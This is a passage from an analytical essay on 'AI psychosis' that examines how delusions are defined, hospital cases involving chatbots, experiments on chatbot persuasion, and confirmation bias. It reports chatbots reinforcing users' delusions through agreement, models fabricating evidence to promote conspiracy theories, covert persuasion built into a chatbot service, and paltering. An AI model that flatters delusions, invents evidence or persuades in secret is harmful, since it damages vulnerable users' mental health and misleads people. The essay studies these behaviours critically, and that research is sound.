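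Her doctors had judged the belief false mainly because the person with the best reason to lie said it was. A researcher reading chat logs could make the same mistake. If she had asked a chatbot about her husband and it had agreed with her, a researcher relying on her medical notes would have recorded the chatbot as reinforcing a delusion.

### Overvalued ideas, conspiracy theories, faith and error

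If falsity can't settle whether a belief is a delusion, more depends on how the person holds it. The easiest case is a plain error, as when a chatbot invents a court ruling and the user believes it is real until a colleague looks it up. Nielsen and Osler warn that false beliefs acquired this way can look delusional to an outsider. The simplest check is to show the person the correction.

An *overvalued idea* is harder to separate from a delusion. Palo Alto University's *What is delusional disorder* defines it as an unreasonable belief that the person holds with some doubt. The page also describes research suggesting that three other features point to a delusion: abrupt onset, implausible content, and relative indifference to what others think of the belief. The beliefs in chatbot cases are often wildly implausible, but Au Yeung and colleagues describe a gradual slide from everyday use, which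 is more typical of an overvalued idea.

Whether evidence changes a person's mind can depend on who supplies it. One man was convinced that the theory he had developed with a chatbot's help would change the world. He asked Google's Gemini to review it, and when Gemini called it an example of how language models can produce convincing but false stories, he lost his certainty at once. The psychologist Derrick Hull, whose comments to *Rolling Stone* appear in Futurism's *Chatbot on the Brain*, says that people with schizophrenia do not regain insight so fast. The man may only ever have had an overvalued idea, but if he had been dismissing his friends' objections for weeks, a psychiatrist who met him then could reasonably have called the belief fixed. It is worth trying a source that the person trusts before concluding that nothing will change their mind.

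Conspiracy theories also resist evidence, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they differ more clearly from delusions in their effects. A conspiracy theory often gives people company and may ease their anxiety, whereas a delusion tends to cut a person off from others. Still, some delusions are comforting for a while, and some conspiracy theories wreck families. A chatbot user with a strange theory may feel he has company, but Nielsen and Osler observe that a conspiracy group, unlike a chatbot, consists of other people.

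Religious beliefs raise the question of why the definition of delusion exempts beliefs that are common in a person's culture. In the medical guide *Delusions*, Chen-MacLean and Ruble advise caution about calling a belief delusional when nobody can know with reasonable certainty whether it is true. The woman who believed that she could communicate with her dead brother would not seem unusual for that in a church whose members expect to hear from the dead, but her belief that ChatGPT was testing her would still stand out.

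Critics of the exemption, whose case the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises, see no principled reason why sharing a belief should stop it being a delusion. The exemption also makes group delusions impossible by definition. The most common delusional theme in the Human Line reports is that AI is conscious, and many American adults already believe this. If that belief became ordinary, the exemption would reduce the number of chatbot users counted as deluded without any of them having recovered.

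### Preoccupation, distress and action

No single feature settles whether a belief is a delusion, so clinicians also look at how the belief affects the person's life. The psychologist Daniel Freeman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes delusions as unfounded, firmly held and resistant to change, but also as preoccupying, distressing and socially disruptive. In practice, clinicians ask separately how sure the person is, how much of the day they spend thinking about the belief, how much it upsets them, and what they have done because of it.

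A woman could be as sure as Paul that her chatbot is conscious, with a credence of 0.95, but think about it for only a few minutes a week and find it interesting. Paul thinks about it all day, has cut his sleep to four hours and believes he has a mission. A survey that measured only credence would give them the same score.

Delusions also differ in how far they spread through a person's other beliefs. A man may believe that an impostor has replaced his wife, yet show no concern for her and never look for her. Philosophers call such a delusion *circumscribed*. It becomes *elaborated* if he forms related beliefs, for instance that the impostor plans to poison him. A chatbot could elaborate a delusion without making the person surer of it. The Danish student might have been just as certain about the Herd if ChatGPT had never connected it with the news, but he would have had fewer reasons to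 go to parliament.

Distress is the least reliable of these measures. Many of the delusions in chatbot cases are grandiose, and believing that a conscious machine has chosen you alone can be thrilling. Giving up a delusion can also hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical man who has believed for years that he is a famous broadcaster, and who becomes depressed when he accepts that he has been ill. In *What Makes a Belief Delusional?*, Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett separate defining features that concern truth and evidence from those that concern harm to the person. Families usually call a doctor because of the harm, although the manuals define delusions mostly by evidence.

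### Different illnesses under one label

Jaspers also distinguished the *form* of an experience (what kind of experience it is) from its *content* (what it is about). A person can see, remember, imagine or hallucinate a white mouse. The content is the same each time, but the form differs, and only the hallucination would interest a psychiatrist.

Nielsen and Osler, who are philosophers, use this distinction against the label "AI psychosis". If AI as the content is what unites the cases, they argue, the label groups together illnesses that have little else in common. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but they may need different treatment. If the form unites the cases, there is nothing new to name, because psychiatrists have long known messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions. (The DSM-5 treats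 persecution and grandiosity as themes, which makes them content rather than form. The argument survives this, since such delusions occur in many disorders either way.)

The hospital cases support this. One patient had taken a large quantity of drugs, another turned out to have bipolar disorder, and a third had bromide poisoning. Treating them all for "AI psychosis" would have been bad medicine, so the argument against a new diagnosis is a good one. It is a weak argument against recording that a chatbot was involved, because doctors can do that without treating the patients alike, just as they record cannabis use in patients with many different diagnoses.

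Part of the complaint concerns an old definition. Nielsen and Osler criticise a 2025 paper by Au Yeung and others for defining "AI psychosis" as the onset or worsening of adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use. That definition would include a person whose anxiety worsened after long conversations with a chatbot. In 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues limited the definition to psychotic symptoms.

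### Delusions with little else

Another objection is that "psychosis" is too broad a word for what people have reported. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his team surveyed cases reported in the press. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, these cases showed clear signs of delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought.

Au Yeung and colleagues, who include Morrin, compare the published accounts with the manuals symptom by symptom. When users describe a "voice", they are mostly reading a tone or an intention into text. Their speech is coherent, but some write long, rambling documents with the chatbot and adopt its associations. They willingly hand their decisions to the chatbot, whereas some patients with psychosis feel that an outside force controls them against their will. They withdraw from other people but still want company,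 which they seek from the chatbot. The comparison relies partly on the writers' clinical impressions, and they did not count how often each pattern occurred.

A reporter interviewing a family is less likely to find disordered thought than a psychiatrist who examines the patient. The patients who reached hospital often had more than delusions. The 13-year-old girl heard voices, and several others were manic. "Delusion" is therefore the better word for most cases in the press, but it leaves out much of what was wrong with some patients. It is also hard to say exactly when a case doesn't count as psychosis because, as Nielsen and Osler note, neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11 properly defines "psychosis".

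### From the air loom to the chatbot

Machines have appeared in delusions for at least two centuries. In 1810 John Haslam published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. In 1885 the psychiatrist Victor Kandinsky described a patient who thought that people he called "currentors" were using a machine to put disturbing images into his head. By 2004 psychiatrists were discussing a patient's experience of being a webcam. Nielsen and Osler use these examples to warn against declaring a new illness whenever a new technology appears in delusions. They quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that nobody can have a delusion about Jesuits without having learned about them.

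Morrin says in Pharmaceutical Technology's *AI psychosis* that people used to have delusions *about* technology and now have them *with* technology. Matthews had to imagine everything the air loom did. A chatbot user receives actual sentences that take up the delusion and add to it, and can build on them in the next message. Au Yeung and colleagues think no earlier technology could influence beliefs in both directions like this.

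That does distinguish a chatbot from an air loom, but other people have always been able to reinforce a delusion by agreeing with it. Chatbots add agreement that is available at any hour, for as long as the user wants to discuss the subject. This may well make delusions worse or more frequent, but it does not show that the illness is new. Nielsen and Osler accept that the relationship between user and chatbot may be new to psychiatry, and reject only the claim that there is a new disorder.

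### Whether the rates would be higher

Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, clinics would probably be seeing far more cases, given how many people use chatbots. They conclude that chatbots more likely aggravate existing problems.

The argument works only against a large effect. Suppose that a region has a million adults, that 300 of them have a first episode of psychosis in an average year, and that one in ten uses chatbots heavily. Heavy users would normally account for 30 of the 300 episodes. If heavy use raised their risk by half, they would have 45 episodes instead, and the region would have 315. Chance alone typically moves a yearly count of this size by about 17 in either direction, so nobody looking at the total would notice the extra 15. But if the same thing happened to 80 million heavy users around the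 world, there would be 12,000 additional first episodes a year.

If the risk rose tenfold instead, the heavy users would have 300 episodes, and the region's total would almost double to 570. Psychiatrists would notice that without a special study. The wave that Torous expected at his clinic didn't come, which is some evidence against a huge effect but almost no evidence either way about a modest one.

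The hospital searches do not provide the missing evidence, because they covered only people already in psychiatric care. A proper test of the argument would compare how often heavy chatbot users and otherwise similar people become psychotic for the first time. Nielsen and Osler do not cite such a comparison.

Even a good comparison would answer only part of the question, because a chatbot that made existing delusions stronger or longer-lasting would leave the number of first episodes unchanged. The conference abstract *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the evidence so far indicates that chatbots reinforce delusions rather than cause new cases of schizophrenia, and that nobody knows how common the problem is. Schizophrenia is only one psychotic illness, so this conclusion would not rule out that ChatGPT set off the Danish student's short manic episode.

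Nielsen and Osler have a better argument against the term "AI-induced psychosis", which is that mental illnesses rarely have one simple cause. They compare the term to "job loss psychosis", which would caricature how someone became ill after losing a job. Psychiatrists do speak of substance-induced psychosis, although a person's predisposition matters there too. But they have much more evidence that drugs contribute to psychosis than that chatbots do.

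### Stigma and ordinary attachment

The label "psychosis" can also do harm. Some users fall in love with a chatbot, or grieve when an update changes its personality. Nielsen and Osler think these may be predictable and even appropriate responses to products that companies designed to win affection. We don't consider a filmgoer ill for mourning a character. If such users expect to be called psychotic, they may hide their attachment from the relatives and doctors who could notice if it turned into something worse.

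Au Yeung and colleagues share the worry about stigma and add that people already use the label for emotional dependence, mania without psychosis, and, in internet slang, ordinary heavy use. They also warn that a well-known label can change the people it describes. Someone who reads about "AI psychosis" may start to interpret an odd experience in those terms, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and then report symptoms that fit the label better than the original experience did.

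These fears are reasonable, but neither paper offers data on whether the name discourages people from seeking help. Publicity can also have the opposite effect. A newspaper article eventually led the Danish student's psychiatrist to his chat log, and the newspaper might not have covered a less dramatic subject.

### The case for recognising it

Au Yeung and colleagues say that recognising chatbot-related psychosis as a distinct condition would help by making doctors more likely to ask about chatbots. They compare this with gaming disorder, which drew attention to problem gaming after it entered the diagnostic manuals. They would like doctors to take a "technological history" from patients with a first psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour. It would cover which chatbots the patient uses, for how long and at what hours, whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it is conscious,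 whether its replies have affected important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using it.

Recognition would also help research. At present, one team may count anyone with a delusion about AI, while another requires evidence that the person used a chatbot. Agreed criteria would let them compare results. Regulators could then collect reports of harm. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Treatment guidelines and support groups could follow.

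Most of these benefits do not depend on a new diagnosis. A hospital can add questions about chatbots to its admission form now. Researchers need a shared definition of a case, but that definition could cover several diagnoses. A scheme for reporting side effects can record that a patient became manic after taking a drug without naming a new disease after the drug. Au Yeung and colleagues say that the harms require action whether or not diagnostic manuals recognize the condition.

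Existing diagnoses may also be enough. Like Nielsen and Osler, they mention *acute and transient psychotic disorder*, an ICD-11 diagnosis for psychosis that starts suddenly and usually clears within weeks or a few months. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the cases reported in the press fit this diagnosis. It would not have fit the Danish student or the 13-year-old girl, since doctors diagnosed both with manic illnesses.

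Of the term's benefits, pressure on companies depends most on a memorable name. Public concern about "AI psychosis" has already led companies to add safeguards and attorneys general to make demands. Nielsen and Osler object to the term but agree that it is useful for this purpose. As an example of its limits, they note that OpenAI responded to the outcry over sycophancy by making ChatGPT less agreeable with GPT-5, then made it friendlier again within weeks, after many users complained that it was cold.

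### The rival names

Writers have proposed several alternatives to "AI psychosis". Some only specify a narrower technology, such as "chatbot psychosis", from the title of Kumari and Otermans (2026). Others change which symptoms the name covers or what it implies about the cause.

| Name | What it covers | What it implies about cause |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis", "chatbot psychosis" | Psychosis | Nothing explicit, but it suggests that the technology is responsible |
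| "AI-induced psychosis" | Psychosis | Using AI brought the psychosis on |
| "AI-associated psychosis" | Psychosis | The psychosis and the AI use occurred together |
| "AI-associated delusions" | Delusions | The delusions and the AI use occurred together |
| "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" | Everything from small changes in outlook to severe illness | An association, although "destabilisation" hints at an effect |
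| "AI delusional disorder" | Delusions with few other psychotic symptoms | Nothing explicit, but it suggests a distinct disorder linked to AI |
| "Chatbot-reinforced delusion" | Delusions | The chatbot's replies helped to form, elaborate or maintain the belief |

"AI-associated psychosis", the term Au Yeung and colleagues prefer, is the safest choice for a doctor who knows that a psychotic patient used a chatbot heavily but has not seen the conversations. "AI-associated delusions", the term used in *Delusions by design?*, is equally cautious about cause and more accurate when delusions are the only symptom. "AI delusional disorder" would be narrower than it sounds, because delusional disorder is an existing diagnosis that requires at least a month of delusions without other prominent psychotic symptoms. It would be a poor fit for the woman looking for her brother, whose first episode cleared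 within about a week of admission.

Calling a case "chatbot-reinforced delusion" is a stronger claim than using one of the "associated" names, so it needs stronger evidence, preferably a chat log. But the claim concerns only the belief, not the whole illness, so it could be true of the man who took psilocybin even if the drugs alone made him manic.

The name changes who gets counted. A loose definition of "AI-associated psychosis" would include both the man with bromide poisoning and Caldwell and Ho's patient. "Chatbot-reinforced delusion" would exclude the first man, and nobody could tell whether it applies to the second without his chat logs.

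## Persuasion by chatbots

A psychiatrist reading a chat log has to guess what the patient would have believed without the chatbot. Persuasion researchers can measure a chatbot's effect on beliefs because they decide who talks to it and what it argues for. Since 2024, they have run such experiments with more than 100,000 participants. They have found that chatbots are good at changing minds, so a simple explanation of chatbot-reinforced delusion might be that it is a stronger form of ordinary persuasion.

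### The parts of persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion broadly, as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. By that definition, whatever happened to Paul over his five weeks was also persuasion. The campaign group persuaded Marta in a narrower sense, which requires a sender who has already chosen a position, a message that argues for it, and a change in belief that would not have happened without the message.

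The last requirement is why experiments need a control group. Marta's credence rose from 0.3 to 0.6, but it might have risen to 0.35 if she had just thought about the charge for twenty minutes. In that case the chatbot's effect was 0.25, not 0.3. Researchers estimate how much credence would have changed anyway by having similar people talk to a chatbot about something else.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A randomly chosen 60% then spent about eight minutes with a chatbot that had been given their evidence and told to talk them out of the theory. The others chatted about an unrelated topic,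 such as firefighters or American medicine. Everyone then rated the sentence again. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group.

*Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the paper and the analysis code applied the screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the average reduction at about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The exact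 figures may change a little, but the effect looks real.

### How far beliefs move, and for how long

The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a chatbot to argue for or against it. They used no control group because people in earlier control groups had hardly changed their minds. Instead, they compared each person's belief before and after the conversation.

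Most of the other large experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults over 707 political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) used shorter conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and about a ballot measure in Massachusetts. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) summarises the American results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), chatbots were more persuasive than every group of humans they were compared with, including professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

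| Experiment | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's side, on a 100-point scale | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Americans who believed a conspiracy theory | 16.8 and 12.3 points in two experiments | No detectable fading after two months |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Americans unsure about a conspiracy theory | 13.6 points for the theory, 12.1 against it, in the first experiment | The researchers corrected the false claims at once |
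| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 British adults | 9.4 points in an average condition | 36% to 42% of the effect after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Voters in three countries | Nearly 4 points in the American election, according to Petrova | About a third after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 people who answered again later | 12.9 points for chatbots, 7.3 for human persuaders | 1.9 and 0.4 points after five to ten months |

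These are sizeable effects for a few minutes of text. The shifts Lin and colleagues measured were larger than those political advertising typically produces. But the effects average around ten points, and the political ones mostly wear off. The effect on conspiracy theories lasted longer, perhaps because most sources people encounter afterwards support their new view, while people who change their minds about a tax soon hear the other side again. This explanation is a guess, and the studies differ in too many other ways to test it.

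### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The number of factual claims seems to matter most. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the user's moral values. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

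The contest with human experts supports the same conclusion. A chatbot made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced it to write messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and no longer had an advantage over debaters who had practised against it. They can't say whether each claim adds a little to the persuasive effect, whether more claims make it more likely that one will suit the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

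Debunking seems to depend more on the arguments than on the messenger. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports that it also works when researchers present the chatbot as a human expert. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people that varied the debunking conversation in eight ways, and debunking still worked with most of the changes.

Training also affects how persuasive a chatbot is. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Companies that train chatbots on human ratings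 use a similar technique, but they reward answers that people like. This system rewarded movement towards a position somebody had chosen.

Personalisation added little. Giving the models people's opinions, their reasons and sometimes their age and politics increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and never by more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message. We can't infer much from these results about the Danish student, who had given ChatGPT 200 pages of his diary, which is far more personal information than a party affiliation and a paragraph of reasons.

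### The cost in accuracy

Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 study as accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Their most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt got about 30% of its claims wrong.

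The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make up information, and it produced more falsehoods without becoming more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts starts to include false ones. People also had trouble spotting false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

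Requiring accuracy matters more when the chatbot is arguing for a false position. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, but its effect when debunking them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. This is consistent with the political results if we assume that there are many true claims for and against a road charge, but few that support a faked moon landing.

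Telling a chatbot to be truthful doesn't make it neutral. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, inaccuracies were uneven between the political sides "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", according to a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025).

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion gives people reasons that they can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses that examination, for instance by inventing evidence, hiding who is behind the message, or omitting a fact that would obviously change the listener's mind. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes the ideal as people weighing the evidence for a range of views and yielding only to the "unforced force of the better argument". Rational persuasion and manipulation both fall under persuasion as defined here, because in both a sender argues for a chosen position.

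A person can be manipulated into a true belief or rationally persuaded of a false one. Suppose the charge in Marta's city really would reduce traffic, but the campaign group invented the figures that convinced her. The group has manipulated her into a true belief. If the group had instead honestly passed on the best available study, and that study later turned out to contain an error, she would have reached a false belief by rational persuasion.

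The conspiracy experiments show both mismatches. About nine in ten of the theories that participants chose were false, so a chatbot arguing against one was usually right. Yet when Costello and colleagues removed the model's safeguards and allowed it to lie, 12% of the claims it made while debunking were false, so some people presumably moved towards the truth because of invented evidence. When the model was instructed to be truthful, only 6% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were false, yet belief in the theories still rose.

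The second case is an example of *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. Marta's chatbot could cite a real 20% fall in traffic in another city and leave out that traffic was back to normal a year later. A fact-checker checking each claim would find nothing to correct. To detect paltering, a researcher has to ask what a fair account would have included, which takes more judgement than checking a number.

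### How these conversations differ from Paul's

In all these experiments somebody fixed the direction in advance. Costello and colleagues could make belief in the same sort of theory go up or down by changing the instructions. Nobody told Paul's chatbot to convince him that it was conscious and had chosen him, so there is no instruction to reverse. The direction came out of the conversation, in which his own messages supplied much of the material. (Agreement with what the user already thinks needs different experiments, which hold the user's opinion fixed and look at the replies.)

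Chatbots do not always follow instructions to persuade. When Costello and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied.

The experimental conversations were also short, typically about six to fourteen minutes, while the father who asked about pi spent more than 300 hours. The best evidence on longer use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone)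 whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others had a normal chatbot, and some of these participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion had a barely detectable effect, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote on the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

The experiment doesn't show that long use is harmless, because the participants heard very little persuasion. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and conversation prompts to the service, 40% of the people assigned to the secret persuader never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Those whose chatbot favoured the policy averaged three such conversations in eight weeks, and those whose chatbot opposed it averaged fewer than two. A persuader who wants to stay hidden has to wait for users to bring the subject up, but in a delusional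 spiral the user returns to it every night. The experiment is therefore reassuring about a company that secretly tries to steer its users' politics, but we can learn almost nothing about Paul from it.

### Whether a delusion is only more persuasion

If a chatbot can argue someone into a conspiracy theory within minutes, perhaps five weeks of conversation simply do more of the same. This seems plausible given one participant in Costello and colleagues' second experiment, who was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour and rated the idea at 49 out of 100. After GPT-4o, with its normal safeguards, supplied fabricated evidence, the rating rose to 99, which made the participant about as certain as Paul at that moment.

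Then a second GPT-4o conversation rebutted the false claims, and the rating dropped to 10. Other participants' ratings moved in the same direction, but by less. In the first experiment, the chatbot that promoted the theories raised belief by 13.6 points from an average of about 55. The correction then lowered it by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Paul's belief, by contrast, did not change when his sister showed him a correction.

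The comparison is not quite fair to the objection, because the participants had held their new belief for only a few minutes, the researchers told them that the chatbot had misled them, and the correction came from the same kind of source as the error. Paul has had weeks to arrange his life around his belief, and his correction came from a relative he may have stopped trusting on the subject. After five weeks of fresh evidence for chemtrails, the participant might have been as hard to correct as Paul. The experiments cannot rule that out, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment that could.

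But besides a large shift in belief, this defence of the objection relies on time, repetition, or changes in the person's life to explain why the belief stops responding to evidence. Persuasion is a way for a belief to change, while delusion is a state a belief can be in, so persuasion can lead to delusion without being a milder version of it. ChatGPT may well have persuaded the Danish student, in the broad sense, that the news confirmed his ideas about the Herd, but that doesn't explain why he could not be talked out of them. The objection would be much stronger if researchers followed people after ordinary persuasion and found that those whose beliefs had shifted most became steadily less responsive to correction.

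Behaviour gives another reason for doubt. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. When told to promote the theory, three of the four models strengthened belief considerably but had little effect on people's willingness to post in its favour. The student, by contrast, wrote to several prominent politicians.

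This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ordinary persuasion can also affect belief and action separately. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing occurred mainly among people who already supported the cause. A chatbot might similarly push a deluded person to act without making them more certain of the delusion.

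### Who was not in the experiments

The participants were mostly paid online volunteers, and the researchers did not recruit patients. In the first 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues turned away 70 of 1,190 people for failing a test of coherent writing and another 13 for failing attention checks. These are sensible precautions against bots and careless answers, but they would also tend to exclude people with disordered thought. Anyone in a severe manic episode would be unlikely to complete the questionnaire.

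The samples were large enough that a few participants must have been prone to psychosis, but an average would not reveal a severe reaction in two or three of them. The 2026 conspiracy experiments show that some people are much easier to persuade than others. The gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was about 18 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more shifted further, while frequent users shifted less. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, hours of use alone would be a poor guide to who is at risk. But "frequent use" in a survey probably means something much less intense than talking to a chatbot all night.

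### Whether debunking works on delusions

Debunking has changed the minds of many people who believed conspiracy theories, by answering the particular evidence that had convinced them. Psychologists had often treated these beliefs as nearly immune to evidence, on the view that believers need them to be true. But a belief can look fixed because the person has only heard general objections. Before a doctor or researcher calls a belief incorrigible, it is worth checking whether anyone has replied to the person's actual reasons.

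Debunking can also work while a conspiracy theory is still new. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. They found that a five-turn conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attempt.

There is less reason to expect the same from a delusion. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was smaller for people who said the theory was important to their worldview. Among those who gave it the highest importance rating, belief fell by only 5.8 points, less than half the average effect in either experiment. Paul's belief is about his own purpose in life, which is presumably harder to give up than a theory about the moon landing. Costello and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the method would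 work even on people who take part in conspiracy groups or events, who are not necessarily ill.

If a chatbot quickly talked someone out of a belief, that would also suggest the belief had not been a delusion, as it did for the man who lost faith in his theory when Gemini criticised it. An experiment on delusions would therefore have to enrol people whom clinicians had already diagnosed, and track their preoccupation and behaviour as well as how strongly they held the belief. It would also have to check for harm, since a patient might fit the chatbot's arguments into the delusion.

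The woman looking for her brother believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Someone with that belief can take any disagreement as part of the test.

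## Motivated reasoning and the search for agreement

In the persuasion experiments, a researcher picked the conclusion and the chatbot argued for it. Devon picked his own conclusion when he asked only for reasons why road charges fail. Psychologists have studied this kind of one-sided reasoning for decades. Their main difficulty is showing that it comes from what people want, since what people already believe can have the same effect.

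### What a wish can do

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal people bring to a question. Someone with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a *directional goal* wants a particular answer. Either goal can affect which memories a person searches and which rules they apply to the evidence.

Much of the evidence on accuracy goals comes from experiments in which researchers told people they would have to justify their judgements to others. In a simulated murder trial, people who expected this gave less undue weight to the evidence they heard first. The warning worked only if it came before the evidence, so it seems to change how people take in evidence and not just how cautiously they report a verdict. Trying to be accurate doesn't always help. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions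 about someone were more likely than others to let irrelevant details make those predictions less extreme.

The most important part of Kunda's account is that directional goals don't let people believe whatever they like. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different conclusion. But if she has failed every exam, she will probably have to accept that her prospects are poor.

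Devon is under the same constraint. He has read about a city where a road charge reduced traffic, so he couldn't easily convince himself that none ever has. But he can convince himself that his own city is different, because there are some reasons to think so.

### One-sidedness without a wish

People also favour a hypothesis when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence, mostly unwittingly, in ways that favour what one already believes or happens to be testing. He distinguishes a motivated form, in which people defend a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated form.

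The standard example of the unmotivated form is a task that Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter shows people the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule that produced them. People propose other triplets, and the experimenter tells them whether each one fits. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test it with triplets such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", every such triplet fits, and they never find out that their guess is too narrow. Testing 1-2-3 would have shown them. People presumably don't care whether the rule involves even numbers, so the mistake doesn't come from wanting a particular answer.

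Testing 8-10-12 can't show which rule is right, because the answer would be yes under either. Nickerson explains this with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is close to 1, the observation provides almost no evidence about the hypothesis, however well it fits. People tend to consider only how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true.

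Devon's list has the same weakness. A chatbot asked for ten reasons why road charges fail will give ten, whether the charges usually fail or usually work. He can therefore learn something from the quality of the reasons, but not from their number.

Even ordinary one-sided arguing may not come from a wish for one side to be right. People asked to think about a controversial issue mostly come up with reasons for their own side, but in one experiment Nickerson reviews, they could give reasons for the other side when asked. Some psychologists concluded that people lacked the motivation to give these reasons, not the ability. But another researcher found that many people rate one-sided arguments as better than two-sided ones, so they may leave out the other side because they think a good argument is one-sided.

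### Why a motive is hard to prove

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that road charges don't reduce traffic, which puts her odds of being right at 9 to 1. She then reads a study that found they do. That result is three times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. If she trusts the study completely, her odds should fall to 3 to 1, which means being 75% sure.

Now suppose she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the study is informative. An informative study would go against her 25% of the time if she is right and 75% of the time if she is wrong, while an uninformative one would go against her half the time in both cases. Averaging these gives a 37.5% chance of an unfavorable result if she is right and 62.5% if she is wrong. Her odds fall only to 5.4 to 1, which leaves her about 84% sure. This update is correct given her doubts about the study, and it doesn't depend on what she wants to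 be true. But an observer who trusts the study would expect her to move fifteen points rather than six, and may well wrongly conclude that she doesn't want to know.

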